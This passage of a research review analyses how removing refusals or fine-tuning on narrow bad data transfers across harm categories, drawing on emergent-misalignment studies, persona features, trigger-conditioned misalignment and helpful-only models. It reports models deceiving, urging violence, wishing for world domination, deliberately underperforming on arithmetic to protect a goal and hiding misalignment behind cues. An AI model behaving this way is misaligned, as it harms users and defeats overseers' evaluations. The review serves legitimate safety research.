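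The asymmetry between cybersecurity and safety also shrinks in log-odds. Cybersecurity training had 63% as much effect on safety as on cybersecurity, and safety training had 88% as much effect on cybersecurity as on safety. The difference for bias remains large, with a fall of 0.5 after cybersecurity training and 3.7 after safety training. But nobody trained a model on bias, so only cybersecurity and safety can be compared in both directions.

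The contrast is sharper in Qwen. Unlearning cybersecurity refusals reduced them from 93% to 10%, but reduced safety refusals only from 98% to 91%. Unlearning safety refusals reduced them from 98% to 18.3% and cybersecurity refusals from 93% to 13%. Toxicity refusals, which had hardly changed in Mistral, also fell, from 100% to 71%. Measured in log-odds, 33% of the change transferred from cybersecurity to safety and 83% from safety to cybersecurity, although at rates as high as 98% a few prompts can change the log-odds considerably.

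The two Qwen runs also differ in how much of the model they could change. Mushtaq and colleagues used LoRA for cybersecurity but trained all the weights for safety, because LoRA had not worked there. Training all the weights could have increased the spread whatever the category. Asked whether to put a fork in a wall socket, the LoRA-trained Qwen model produced an imitation web-server error headed "Forbidden". Asked about walking off the side of an apartment block, it wrote a short computer function that always returns "False". Unlearning had suppressed the usual wording, but the model still refused. This looks like the split between deciding to refuse and phrasing the refusal. A test that only searched for standard refusal phrases would have wrongly counted the refusal as removed.

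### What the safety category contains

Safety training may reach across categories more because of the training data than because of the model. Mushtaq and colleagues gathered prompts from several broad safety benchmarks and had GPT-3.5 assign each one to a single category. A request about physical danger can also concern crime, medicine or violence, so some of the held-out material was probably in the training set under another label. They also list the benchmark Do Not Answer as a source of the safety prompts, and they take their tests for privacy, medical and legal, and sensitive content from the same benchmark.

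The cybersecurity prompts came from one benchmark and covered two kinds of attack. Mistral's two training sets were about the same size (620 and 637 prompts), so the amount of data can't explain the difference, but its variety might. As in the additive model above, a broad set of safety prompts could transfer more than a narrow set of cybersecurity prompts even if the two categories had equivalent mechanisms.

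The scoring is another problem. For five of the categories, a language model judged whether each answer was a refusal, and it was instructed to count a harmless answer to a harmful request as a refusal. For bias and toxicity, it judged whether the answer was biased or toxic. A model that complied politely would keep a perfect toxicity score, so Mistral's 96.5% does not show that it still refused. The bias questions describe an ambiguous situation and ask, for example, which of two people of different religions planted a bomb, when the right answer is that nobody can tell. Mistral's large fall on these questions could mean that it had become readier to commit to an answer, which is not quite the same as having lost a refusal.

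General compliance may also have risen. Mushtaq and colleagues checked this with XSTest, which includes harmless requests that sound dangerous. After cybersecurity training, the refusal rate on these requests hardly changed, from 42% to 44.5% in Mistral and from 51.5% to 47% in Qwen. After safety training, it fell to 34.5% in Mistral and 10.5% in Qwen. Greater general compliance is therefore a serious alternative explanation for Qwen's safety row, but a weaker one for Mistral's, where refusals of cybersecurity requests collapsed while refusals of harmless ones fell by less than a fifth. Damage to the model's general abilities is unlikely to be the cause in either case, because MMLU accuracy fell by about one point or less in all four unlearning runs.

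The study has no matched control, which would help here because fine-tuning on harmless data can itself change how often a model complies with harmful requests. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six small models on the same 1,000 harmless examples in nine languages and tested them on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 harmful requests covering 44 topics. Training in Portuguese made Gemma-3-4B comply with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese, while the smallest Qwen3 model became less compliant after training in most languages. Since the direction of the effect varies between models, each model needs its own control, and one can't just subtract a standard figure for the effect of fine-tuning.

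### Restoring refusal with a retain set

Mushtaq and colleagues also tried to confine the effect of safety training to the safety category by adding a retain set of refusals from the other categories, together with ordinary harmless instructions. The table shows the resulting refusal rates in per cent.

| Training on safety | Mistral: safety | Mistral: cybersecurity | Mistral: bias | Qwen: safety | Qwen: cybersecurity | Qwen: bias |
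|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.0 | 67.0 | 96.5 | 98.0 | 93.0 | 100.0 |
| Unlearning | 36.6 | 10.0 | 39.5 | 18.3 | 13.0 | 62.0 |
| Unlearning with retain set | 40.9 | 69.5 | 56.5 | 16.1 | 55.0 | 70.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 25.8 | 17.0 | 45.0 | 13.2 | 5.0 | 34.5 |
| Fine-tuning with retain set | 27.7 | 99.0 | 96.0 | 16.1 | 75.0 | 85.0 |

The retain set restored much of the lost refusal and had little effect on the trained category, so the models can refuse cybersecurity requests while complying with most safety requests. This rules out the strictest version of the single-mechanism view, in which no training could make refusal depend on the category of the request.

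It is much weaker evidence of how refusal worked before. Once the training data includes refusals of cybersecurity requests, cybersecurity is no longer a held-out category, and training can create a separation that was not there before, as layered unlearning does on purpose. The 99% in the bottom row suggests that something similar happened here, since Mistral originally refused only 67% of cybersecurity requests. The same model refused just 11.5% of the harmless requests in XSTest, down from 42%. With cybersecurity refusals above their original rate and harmless refusals well below theirs, it is hard to describe the model as having returned to its original state.

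The incomplete recoveries are also hard to interpret. With unlearning, Mistral's bias score rose only from 39.5% to 56.5%, although the retain set had equal amounts of data from each category. Bias and safety may be unusually hard to separate, or the model may have needed more retain data.

### Predicting transfer from similar activations

Mushtaq and colleagues looked for signs of this spread in the models before fine-tuning. For each of the two trained categories, they recorded the activations of 200 prompts at the last token in layer 5, subtracted the average, and took the direction along which the activations varied most. They compared this direction, which they call the concept vector, with the activations of prompts from the other categories. In Mistral, the cybersecurity vector was most similar to safety prompts and the safety vector was similar to prompts from every other category,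 which matched the pattern of transfer.

This agrees with the first-order formula, in which similar activations increase the effect of one item on another. But a vector built this way describes how the prompts within a category differ from one another, and they may differ in length, topic or format as much as in harm. The breadth of the safety prompts could also explain both findings, because a mixed set of prompts would resemble many categories before training and affect many of them afterwards. The comparison uses only two trained categories, and one of them overlaps with nearly every other category. Testing the prediction properly would require training on all seven categories and checking whether similarity predicts the other 40 off-diagonal cells as well as it predicts the two that can be read in both directions.

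### Larger matrices

Kabir and Tiganj (2026), in *Behind Harmful Compliance*, trained models on six harm categories separately and tested each model on sixteen. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own answers, on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Harmful compliance averaged about 4.6 out of 5 and was only slightly higher in the trained category. The model trained on privacy was the main exception.

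This uniform matrix is weaker evidence for one mechanism than it looks, because scores this close to the maximum leave little room for categories to differ. Measuring earlier in training, or training more weakly, might have revealed a pattern of differences. Kabir and Tiganj also did not repeat the runs with different random seeds, so it is unclear whether the privacy exception is real.

Training can also change two models in different ways even if they end up complying equally often. In another experiment, Kabir and Tiganj compared two Qwen models that both complied with nearly all harmful requests, one trained by reinforcement learning and the other by imitation of harmful answers. When the prompt first asked for reflection on safety standards, the harmfulness score fell from 5.0 to 1.0 for the reinforcement learning model, but only from 4.8 to 4.1 for the imitation model. The scores of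 their two Llama models fell by similar amounts, from 5.0 to 2.7 and from 4.9 to 2.5, which does not support their description of this as a general difference between the two kinds of training.

Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-ΔΘ*, produced full matrices in the opposite direction, by making models refuse more. For each of five categories, they located the parts of the network that most influenced refusal and changed only those, usually less than 5% of the weights. They then tested the edited models on SORRY-Bench. These are the refusal rates for Gemma-3-4B in per cent:

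| Strengthened category | Crime | Hate | Health | Legal | Sexual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.9 | 78.0 | 10.0 | 40.0 | 55.0 |
| Crime | 92.8 | 94.0 | 60.0 | 100.0 | 85.0 |
| Hate | 85.0 | 94.0 | 60.0 | 70.0 | 90.0 |
| Health | 93.9 | 96.0 | 50.0 | 100.0 | 90.0 |
| Legal | 85.6 | 90.0 | 50.0 | 90.0 | 95.0 |
| Sexual | 92.2 | 100.0 | 70.0 | 90.0 | 95.0 |

In every column, at least one other category matches or exceeds the strengthened category's rate. The five cells on the diagonal average 84.4% and the other twenty average 84.8%, so the choice of category made no difference on this test. Single cells are unreliable, especially for health and legal advice, which, judging by the rates, had about ten prompts each.

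Kasliwal and colleagues call their method selective because the edited models refused at most 12.8% of harmless requests across all models and categories. This is evidence against a blanket tendency to refuse, and suggests that the added refusals depend on some signal of harm that the categories share. The evidence is fairly weak, though, because the harmless prompts were very mild, such as a request for three adjectives that describe a day. The training used the same stock refusal phrases in every category, so the transfer could also come from shared wording. Successfully adding refusals also does not show that the original refusals had a common source.

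Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, began with a version of Mistral 7B that had no safety training and gave unsafe answers to more than 90% of harmful requests. They taught it to respond safely in one category, either harassment or illegal acts, and held out weapons and misinformation for testing. To keep the test fair, they removed harassment examples that also involved weapons, and examples of illegal acts that also involved misinformation. The narrowly trained models became much safer, both in general and in the held-out categories. Even the least successful one gave harmful answers about 56 percentage points less often than the original, though narrow training worked less well than training on all categories. The original model hardly ever refused, so this transfer can't reflect a refusal mechanism that was already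 at work. Either the training built something broad, or it drew on a general disposition left over from pretraining.

In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) identified weights that help a model write harmful answers of one type, such as malware, and set them to zero. Before testing the effect on another type, such as privacy violations, they likewise excluded prompts that involved both, such as a request for malware that steals personal data. Harmful output fell substantially for nearly all pairs of categories. These results concern the ability to write a harmful answer, which a model needs only after it has failed to refuse, so categories could share that ability but have separate refusal mechanisms. The weights were also hard to separate from the model's ordinary abilities in Mistral-7B-Instruct, which they describe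 as lacking explicit alignment training. Results on Mistral, including the matrix of Mushtaq and colleagues, may therefore be a poor guide to models with more extensive safety training.

Removing refusal in one harm category does not always reduce it equally in the others. *Not All Refusals Are Equal* (2026), which used cybersecurity data but no fine-tuning, reports uneven effects across 24 models. One very large model still refused 44% to 100% of requests in other domains after its cybersecurity refusals had fallen to 7%.

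### Languages as items

Languages are cleaner items than harm categories in one respect, because researchers can keep the content constant by translating the same requests. Poppi, Yong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks*, fine-tuned models on harmful examples in one language and tested them in nine. Training Qwen-2 in English alone raised its share of harmful answers in English from 0% to 50.8%. The share also rose substantially in other languages, though by less: from 0% to 48.6% in Chinese, from 6.1% to 50.2% in Italian, from 3.4% to 42.5% in Arabic and from 9.0% to 40.0% in Bengali.

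Training in Chinese produced more harmful answers in English than in Chinese, so here too a held-out language changed more than the trained one. Poppi and colleagues suggest that the automatic judges may be more sensitive in some languages than in others. What one can infer is also limited because the content stayed the same across languages. A model that has learned to answer a request in English may recognise the same kind of request in Italian by its meaning. The transfer would then show that the languages share an understanding of the request, whether or not they also share a mechanism for refusing it. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) found that removing a refusal direction computed from English raised compliance in every language tested, which is more direct evidence of a shared mechanism.

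Poppi and colleagues also identified the weights through which fine-tuning had affected safety, and found that these overlapped between languages far more than chance would predict. They then repeated the fine-tuning with the shared weights frozen. The models still lost their refusals across languages, through a set of weights that did not overlap with the first. So the spread across languages did not depend on changing any particular shared part. At least one of the two sets must have worked by some route other than disabling the weights identified in the first analysis, such as an override.

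## Emergent misalignment as a transfer test

The refusal experiments trained and tested the same kind of behaviour, answering or refusing harmful requests. In emergent misalignment, training on one narrow task changes behaviour that seems unrelated to it. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025, and *Nature* published their work in January 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with insecure code and no warning about the flaw. The model then suggested violence as a way to make money quickly, told users to electrocute themselves and argued for wiping out humanity.

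Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control data sets. One contained secure code. The other contained the original insecure code, but the users openly asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Neither produced broad misalignment on the standard questions, so insecure code alone apparently did not cause it. Edward Turner and colleagues later produced the effect in smaller open-weight models by training them on bad advice about subjects such as finance and extreme sports.

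In a transfer matrix for this effect, each row is a narrow training set and each column is a kind of misbehaviour, such as deception or discrimination. Most studies reduce a row to one number by asking the model a few open-ended questions and reporting the share of answers that another language model, the judge, rates as misaligned. This number can be unstable. When Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, rescored the same answers with different judges and slightly different cut-off rules, the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on two odd but harmless data sets. The judge rated 5.88% of coherent answers as misaligned after training on unpopular aesthetic preferences, and 4.52% after training on scatological answers. A rate of 5% after training on bad advice would therefore be weak evidence that the badness of the advice mattered.

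### Thirteen training sets and eight behaviours

In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) built the EMERGE benchmark, which fills in the whole matrix. Three of them had also worked on the critique by Gupta and colleagues. The team fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of thirteen data sets, for 104 fine-tunes in total. Six data sets contain incorrect answers about cars, careers, education, finance, law and science. The others cover medicine, maths, political opinions, insecure code, flattery of the user (sycophancy), invented facts (hallucination) and openly evil replies.

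Each fine-tuned model answered about 400 questions for each of eight behaviours, ten times per question. The discrimination questions, for example, describe an ambiguous situation and invite a stereotyped guess, and the deception questions pressure the model to deny a fact. Two judges scored the answers against a separate rubric for each behaviour.

A model trained on insecure code might write malware on request only because it has learned to write bad code. To exclude such cases, Domingues and colleagues sorted the questions into 15 subject areas and removed those in the same area as the training data. They dropped any cell of the matrix that had fewer than 100 questions left, and any cell in which the training data taught the tested behaviour directly.

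Let $r_b(M)$ be the rate of behaviour $b$ in the original model $M$, and $r_b(M')$ the rate after fine-tuning. The benchmark reports the headroom-normalised shift

$$\Delta_b=\frac{r_b(M')-r_b(M)}{1-r_b(M)},$$

which is the fraction of the remaining room for misbehaviour that the training used up. Gemma-4-31B, for instance, already gave deceptive answers to 70% of the deception questions. Training raised this by 12 percentage points on average, out of a possible 30, so the shift is a little over 0.4. For a behaviour that starts near zero, the shift is practically the same as the plain increase.

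Twelve of the thirteen data sets have a matched control with the same prompts but good answers. Averaged over all fine-tunes, the shift was 0.233 for the bad data and −0.023 for the controls. The table gives the averages for each behaviour. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Behaviour | Bad data | Matched control |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 0.429 | −0.114 |
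| Hallucination | 0.254 | 0.029 |
| Discrimination | 0.236 | −0.007 |
| Anti-human sentiment | 0.232 | 0.002 |
| Abusive content | 0.213 | −0.001 |
| Dangerous content | 0.175 | −0.016 |
| Sycophancy | 0.127 | 0.000 |
| CBRN | 0.042 | −0.021 |

This is good evidence that the content of the answers caused the transfer, since the prompts, format and training settings were the same in both columns. For deception, about a fifth of the gap arose because good answers made the models more honest. Insecure code was the only data set without a matched control, since it and secure code shared fewer than 5% of their prompts. It also had the only troubling control result, a shift of 0.275 in Ministral-3-14B from secure code alone. No other control exceeded 0.090.

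Loss of ability doesn't explain much of the transfer either. A model that has forgotten facts will hallucinate more, but across the fine-tunes, lost capability correlated only weakly with shifts in the four behaviours scored against a reference answer, with an absolute correlation of at most 0.27 for each. Ministral is again a partial exception, since it lost 6.7 percentage points on the capability tests and had the largest average shift of any model, at 0.565.

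At the other extreme, Qwen3.8-27B shifted by 0.001, although its training converged. Domingues and colleagues suggest that the architecture may be responsible. Only 16 of the model's 64 layers use ordinary attention, and in the other 48 the LoRA did not change the parts that pass information between tokens. If they are right, the lack of transfer reflects which weights the training could change, as it did when other researchers trained only the last three layers of a model.

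### Equal rates and different behaviours

Domingues and colleagues also gave all 104 fine-tunes the eight questions that Betley and colleagues had used. The resulting single rate tracked the overall amount of change fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.84 to the average shift, but it indicated much less well which behaviours had changed. In 68% of the 1,317 pairs of fine-tunes with identical rates, at least one behaviour differed by more than 0.20. The largest difference within a pair had a median of 0.28, compared with 0.07 when they scored the same fine-tune on different samples of questions.

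The single rate can also miss transfer. Averaged over the eight models, fine-tuning on insecure code and on bad maths both gave a rate of 0.00 on the eight questions. Yet insecure code shifted discrimination by 0.18, and bad maths shifted deception by 0.31. A researcher who used only the eight questions would have reported that neither data set had any effect outside its own domain.

The 68% is weak evidence that the behaviours have separate mechanisms, because the pairs mix different models as well as different data. The base rate of deception ranged from 40% in one model to 70% in another, so even a single cause could produce different profiles. The 68% does show that equal rates are no reason to think two fine-tunes changed the same thing.

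### Counting the dimensions of the shifts

If one cause produced all eight kinds of misbehaviour, their shifts should rise and fall together. Domingues and colleagues tested this by calculating the correlation between every two behaviours across the 104 fine-tunes. The eigenvalues $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_8$ of this 8-by-8 table measure how much of the variation lies along each of eight perpendicular axes. The effective dimensionality is

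$$D=\frac{\left(\sum_k\lambda_k\right)^2}{\sum_k\lambda_k^2}.$$

The eigenvalues add up to 8. If all the behaviours were perfectly correlated, one eigenvalue would be 8 and the rest zero, so $D=64/64=1$. If the behaviours were uncorrelated, every eigenvalue would be 1 and $D=64/8=8$.

In the data, the first axis accounted for 77.5% of the variation, the second for 9.8% and the third for 4.1%. That leaves 8.6% for the other five, or about 1.7% each if they share it equally. In terms of these shares, $D$ is one divided by the sum of their squares:

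$$D\approx\frac{1}{0.775^2+0.098^2+0.041^2+5\times0.017^2}\approx\frac{1}{0.613}\approx1.63.$$

When Domingues and colleagues shuffled the behaviour labels, $D$ averaged 7.38. It stayed below 8 because 104 data points always show some correlation by chance. $D$ would be about 1.63 if every pair of behaviours had a correlation of 0.74. Using plain differences instead of headroom-normalised shifts raised $D$ only from 1.63 to 1.67.

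So the eight behaviours largely move together. Whether this is evidence of one mechanism inside a model depends on what varies between the data points. Before computing the correlations, Domingues and colleagues subtracted each data set's average profile so that data sets targeting different behaviours would not distort the result. This keeps the differences between models.

Suppose that every behaviour has its own mechanism, but that some models change more than others in response to any training. Write $s_m$ for the susceptibility of model $m$, and $c_{db}$ for the effect of data set $d$ on behaviour $b$ in a model of susceptibility 1. The shift is then $s_m c_{db}$, and subtracting the data set's average leaves

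$$(s_m-\bar s)\,c_{db},$$

where $\bar s$ is the average susceptibility. In a susceptible model every behaviour lies above the average, and in a resistant one every behaviour lies below it. If the effects $c_{db}$ are all positive and fairly similar, $D$ comes out close to 1 although there are eight mechanisms.

The published results look a lot like this. Ministral had the largest average shift on all eight behaviours, and Qwen3.8-27B had the smallest or tied for the smallest on seven. The models also ranked in a similar order across training sets, with an average correlation of 0.80 between pairs of sets. Computing $D$ from just the eight models' average shifts gives about 1.3, whereas unrelated behaviours would give about 4 with so few models. The common axis may therefore mostly reflect how easily each model changes.

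The amount of learning could have the same effect. Zhang and colleagues found that misalignment in Qwen and Phi-4 models usually increased as training loss fell. If one model learns more than another from the same data, all its misbehaviours can increase together, even if they have different mechanisms. Subtracting each model's average as well as each data set's would remove much of this variation, and the remainder would be better evidence about mechanisms.

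The departures from the common axis are also hard to interpret. Deception dominates the second axis and CBRN the third, so these behaviours may have partly separate causes. But the judges agreed least with a human rater on these two, with Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect) between 0.30 and 0.44. These estimates come from only about 22 answers per behaviour, but systematic misjudgement could make a behaviour look more separate than it is. Gupta and colleagues add that MASK, the source of the deception questions, does not clearly separate deception from following instructions. A fine-tuned model that yields more easily to pressure would then count as more deceptive.

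### Why some questions change more than others

Misalignment also varies from question to question within one fine-tuned model. Zhang and colleagues report average harmlessness scores from 73 to 99 out of 100 across questions. To test whether these differences can be predicted before fine-tuning, they measured how strongly the original model's activations for each question pointed along 150 random directions. They then fitted a regression from these 150 numbers to the harmlessness score after fine-tuning. On held-out questions, the regression explained 20–50% of the variation in scores.

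Part of the outcome therefore depends on what the original model computes from the question, and something else must account for the rest. This is compatible with a single mechanism because, as with refusal rates, a uniform shift would have the most effect on questions where the original model was already close to answering either way. And since even random directions carry information about a question's topic, the regression may have captured little more than which topics tend to produce misaligned answers.

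Zhang and colleagues point out that if only the original model mattered, every data set would give nearly the same score on a given question, but the scores differed. The scores would also differ if some data sets had a stronger effect overall. The evidence for several mechanisms would be stronger if the questions most affected by one data set were among the least affected by another.

They also built a pair of data sets from human-written answers to chemistry questions, one with the most upvoted answer to each question and one with the most downvoted. The downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but the upvoted ones caused some too, so good answers are not always a neutral control. Subtracting their effect matters more here than in EMERGE, where the controls averaged close to zero.

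### A persona, lost safety training, or an easy solution

One explanation of the transfer is that the training makes the model play a bad character. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for such characters inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few directions, chosen here from 2.1 million learned from pretraining text. They took the 1,000 directions whose activity rose most after fine-tuning on bad advice, steered the original model along each, and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment while leaving at least 90% of answers coherent. The most effective one represents what they call a toxic persona.

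Wang and colleagues chose the ten directions for their ability to cause misalignment, so it is unsurprising that adding them does so. The better evidence is that subtracting them suppressed misalignment in models fine-tuned on different kinds of bad data, which suggests that the different training sets cause misalignment through a common mechanism. Reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning to give bad answers also sometimes mentioned another character, such as a "bad boy persona", in their written reasoning. Their only training signal was a score for each answer, so they could not have copied a malicious style from example answers.

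The persona account explains why one narrow data set can affect many behaviours, but the shared cause it identifies is a cause of bad answers. The original GPT-4o had these directions but seldom used them this way. Its honesty and its lack of prejudice could still have had separate sources, with the persona overriding both. Research on persona vectors, which are directions for single character traits, addresses the same question by starting from the traits.

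According to the erosion account, the shared cause lies in the good behaviour. Giordani argues in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* that fine-tuning on insecure code weakens the effects of earlier alignment training, so the habits of the pretrained model return. The study compares three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the pretrained model, the chat model made from it, and the chat model after training on insecure code. The pretrained and insecure-code versions assigned similar, fairly high probabilities to the words of a harmful answer in which the model wishes to kill dangerous people, while the chat version assigned them much lower probabilities.

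Giordani then subtracted the pretrained model's average activations from the chat model's to get an "alignment direction" in each layer. The insecure-code model stayed close to the chat model along this direction in the early layers and moved toward the pretrained model in the deeper ones. A related analysis found similar directions for insecure code and toxic chat.

Erosion would produce this drift, but so could other causes. A model can move back along one direction while moving somewhere new along thousands of others. Giordani also measured the direction on insecure code, which the third model had learned to write, and did not compare that model with one fine-tuned on secure code. Training on code in general might produce some of the same drift.

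Wang and colleagues have more direct evidence against the simplest version of erosion. They repeated the fine-tuning on a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. Before fine-tuning, this model gave misaligned answers to 7% of the test questions, in a few narrow areas. After training on bad advice, it became about as broadly misaligned as the normal version, even though it had no safety training to erode. It had still been trained to act as a helpful assistant, so the loss of that training remains a possible cause.

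The refusal rates in EMERGE also don't fit well with a general loss of refusal. Each model's average rate across the data sets changed by between −6 and +4 percentage points, and two Gemma models that clearly misbehaved more after fine-tuning refused slightly more. Zhang and colleagues compared misaligned models with the pretrained model question by question. The scores correlated, but only at about 0.3 on the two larger question sets, and their distributions usually differed. Fine-tuning may therefore bring back some of the pretrained model's tendencies, but it does not simply restore that model.

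Soligo and colleagues argue that misalignment spreads because the broad solution is easier to learn than the narrow one. The results of Zhang and colleagues give this some support. They varied how the learning rate rose and fell during training on risky financial advice, hoping that some schedule would lead to a narrower solution. No schedule gave clearly better behaviour at an equal or lower training loss. The largest such advantage was only about 2 to 4 points out of 100, measured on a few hundred test questions. All the runs used the same model and training data, so narrower solutions could exist that these runs did not reach.

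These accounts are partly compatible. A persona learned in pretraining could make the broad solution easy, and weaker safety training could make it easier still. The accounts differ in what the transfer implies about the original model. If safety training has eroded, the good behaviours probably shared some mechanism, but they need not have if fine-tuning strengthened a persona or reached a broad solution because it was easy.

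Gupta and colleagues distinguish evidence that a behaviour occurs from evidence of how it affects users and of what causes it. Even the complete EMERGE matrix shows only how often the behaviours occur, and the matched controls trace them to the training answers. Attributing them to an internal mechanism requires intervening on that mechanism, as Wang and colleagues did by steering. Their result is evidence that the persona is a cause of the new behaviour, but it does not show what had maintained the old one.

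Fast recovery from emergent misalignment may not show that the original safety mechanism survived, because it can depend on a superficial property of the data. Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on about 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code, which could suggest, by analogy with relearned facts, that the mechanism was still there underneath. In the experiments in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples also seemed at first to erase misalignment at once, but much of the effect came from a difference in length between the good and bad answers. Once the researchers had matched the lengths, they could make the models misaligned and aligned again repeatedly.

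### Misalignment behind a trigger

A model that recovers on the standard questions can also remain misaligned under other prompts. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless chat examples. The resulting model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, 0.41% of answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without that request. This rate is small, but the original model gave no misaligned answers under the same prompt.

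They call this conditional misalignment. Earlier experiments had shown signs of it. GPT-4o trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, and 65% when the prompt resembled a coding task. Mixing in harmless data sharpens the contrast, as in the training mix of 20% insecure code, and a small amount is enough. When ordinary chat made up only a tenth of the mix, misalignment was below 0.4% on the standard questions and 25.0% with the coding prompt.

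The data set of insecure code requested for legitimate purposes, which had served as a clean control since the first experiments, had the same problem. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on it and confirmed that misalignment on the standard questions was near zero. When they added a sentence about preparing materials for a class and a note about legitimate purposes to the prompts, an average of 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same additions. The effect was only 0.3% in GPT-4o, so whether the control is clean may depend on the model.

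Some developers add an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour look requested, hoping that the model won't show it without the instruction. This is called inoculation prompting. Dubiński and colleagues tried it on data that included 90 answers matching Hitler's biography, all in an unusual format. Without inoculation, the trained models gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used that format. Most of the models trained with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" almost never did so without the instruction, but nearly always did when it was present. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also made them give the name at a substantial rate. The models seem to have associated the behaviour with some of the instruction's words more than with its meaning.

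The triggered behaviour is as broad as ordinary emergent misalignment. When the cue appears, the model gives harmful advice, endorses extreme views and deceives people on subjects unrelated to the training data. Dubiński and colleagues therefore divide the effect of fine-tuning into an unconditional part, which shows on any prompt, and a conditional part, which needs a cue. A single misalignment rate doesn't separate whether the misbehaviours share a cause from which prompts activate it. They can share a cause even when a model shows none of them on standard questions, because the training has restricted which prompts activate that cause.

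Conditional misalignment also limits the erosion account, because if fine-tuning had destroyed the mechanisms behind good behaviour, the model should behave badly without a cue too. In these models the mechanisms must still work on ordinary prompts, and the cue must either switch them off or switch on something that overrides them.

The effect doesn't always grow with the share of insecure code, either. Averaged over all questions, misalignment under the coding prompt increased with that share. But when the user offered to grant the model one wish, it peaked at an intermediate share and then declined. Dubiński and colleagues trained six models at each of three key shares, and the confidence intervals at the peak and the trough did not overlap. One uniform effect that grew with the amount of bad data would not produce this pattern, so at least some of what the model learned was specific to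 particular combinations of question and prompt.

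## Training on one value or trait and measuring the others

Emergent misalignment starts with training on bad answers, but developers also train models on traits they want, such as helpfulness and empathy. Training one of these traits may shift the others, or each may change separately.

The answer can depend on what one measures. A model's rating of power in a questionnaire is a stated preference, while its moves in a game where it can gain power are choices. A character trait is a broader tendency that appears in many kinds of conversation. Training can change one of these without changing the others.

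### Stated preferences and choices

In *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) lowered one value at a time in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They wrote 594 statements expressing the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, which include power, security and conformity. Each model rated the statements from 1 to 6. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of each model for each value, setting the ratings for that value's statements to 1 and keeping the model's original ratings for all the others.

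Ratings of the target value fell by an average of 2.3 to 2.6 points on new statements. To test whether the models' judgements had changed too, Nie and colleagues used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. GPT-4o had labelled each post with the value most at stake and the verdict that someone who cared little about that value would favour. Their score is positive if fine-tuning made this verdict more likely. The score for security was 60.7 in Qwen3 8B, but the score for conformity was between −2.4 and −3.6 in all three models, even though their conformity ratings had fallen by 1.9 to 3.1 points.

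Wording seems to explain much of this failure. Most of the conformity statements were about obeying rules or holding back. When the researchers rephrased them as things to do, the score became positive in all three models. Rephrasing the statements for universalism (tolerance and protection for all people) in the opposite way took Qwen's score from 14.6 to −11.8. The wording of the training data can therefore prevent transfer from ratings to judgements.

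Training had mixed effects on the models' choices in text-based adventure games. Training to lower achievement reduced all three models' game scores. Training to lower power cut power ratings by 1.5 to 1.9 points, but the games' measure of power-seeking stayed the same in Qwen, rose in Llama and fell in Falcon. The power statements were mostly about legitimate authority and reputation, so the questionnaire and the games may have measured different things under the name "power".

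### Models trained to stop refusing

Developers train a helpful-only model to comply with every request, however harmful. Researchers need such models to measure dangerous capabilities, because ordinary models refuse the test questions. Researchers can also use them to test transfer, by measuring whether training on compliance alone changes the rest of the model's character.

*(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* (2026) examined five existing helpful-only models and found different problems in each. Jinx, a version of Qwen3-32B, was often severely misaligned, suggesting crimes and wishing for world domination in answer to ordinary questions. A helpful-only Claude Sonnet 4 was misaligned much more rarely, and mostly wished for fewer restrictions so it could help users better. A helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 still refused many harmful requests. A helpful-only Opus 4.5 sometimes refused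 too, and it deliberately did badly at arithmetic much more often than the normal version when a high score would threaten a goal it had. All the models except Sonnet 4.5 tended to support users' delusions, including the fifth, a version of Qwen3.5 with its refusal direction removed.

These differences are hard to interpret because the companies have not published how they trained the models. The researchers therefore trained three models themselves to comply with harmful requests, using fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. All three became somewhat misaligned, and the misalignment generally grew during training. Fine-tuning on the same amount of harmless data caused neither harmful compliance nor severe misalignment, so the effect came from the compliance data.

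The trained models also gave harmful answers and very often expressed regret when asked about them afterwards. Jinx and Sonnet 4.5 often did the same. Training had changed these models' behaviour more than their stated views on right and wrong. This fits the earlier evidence that fine-tuning changes the decision to refuse and leaves the recognition of harm mostly intact.

Political censorship is a clearer case of two separable behaviours, because removing refusal left the political slant in place. On topics that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive, the original Qwen3.5 refused 21% of questions and gave pro-party answers to 72.5%. With its refusal direction removed, the model refused none and gave pro-party answers to 96.5%. Some questions that it would have refused now got slanted answers.

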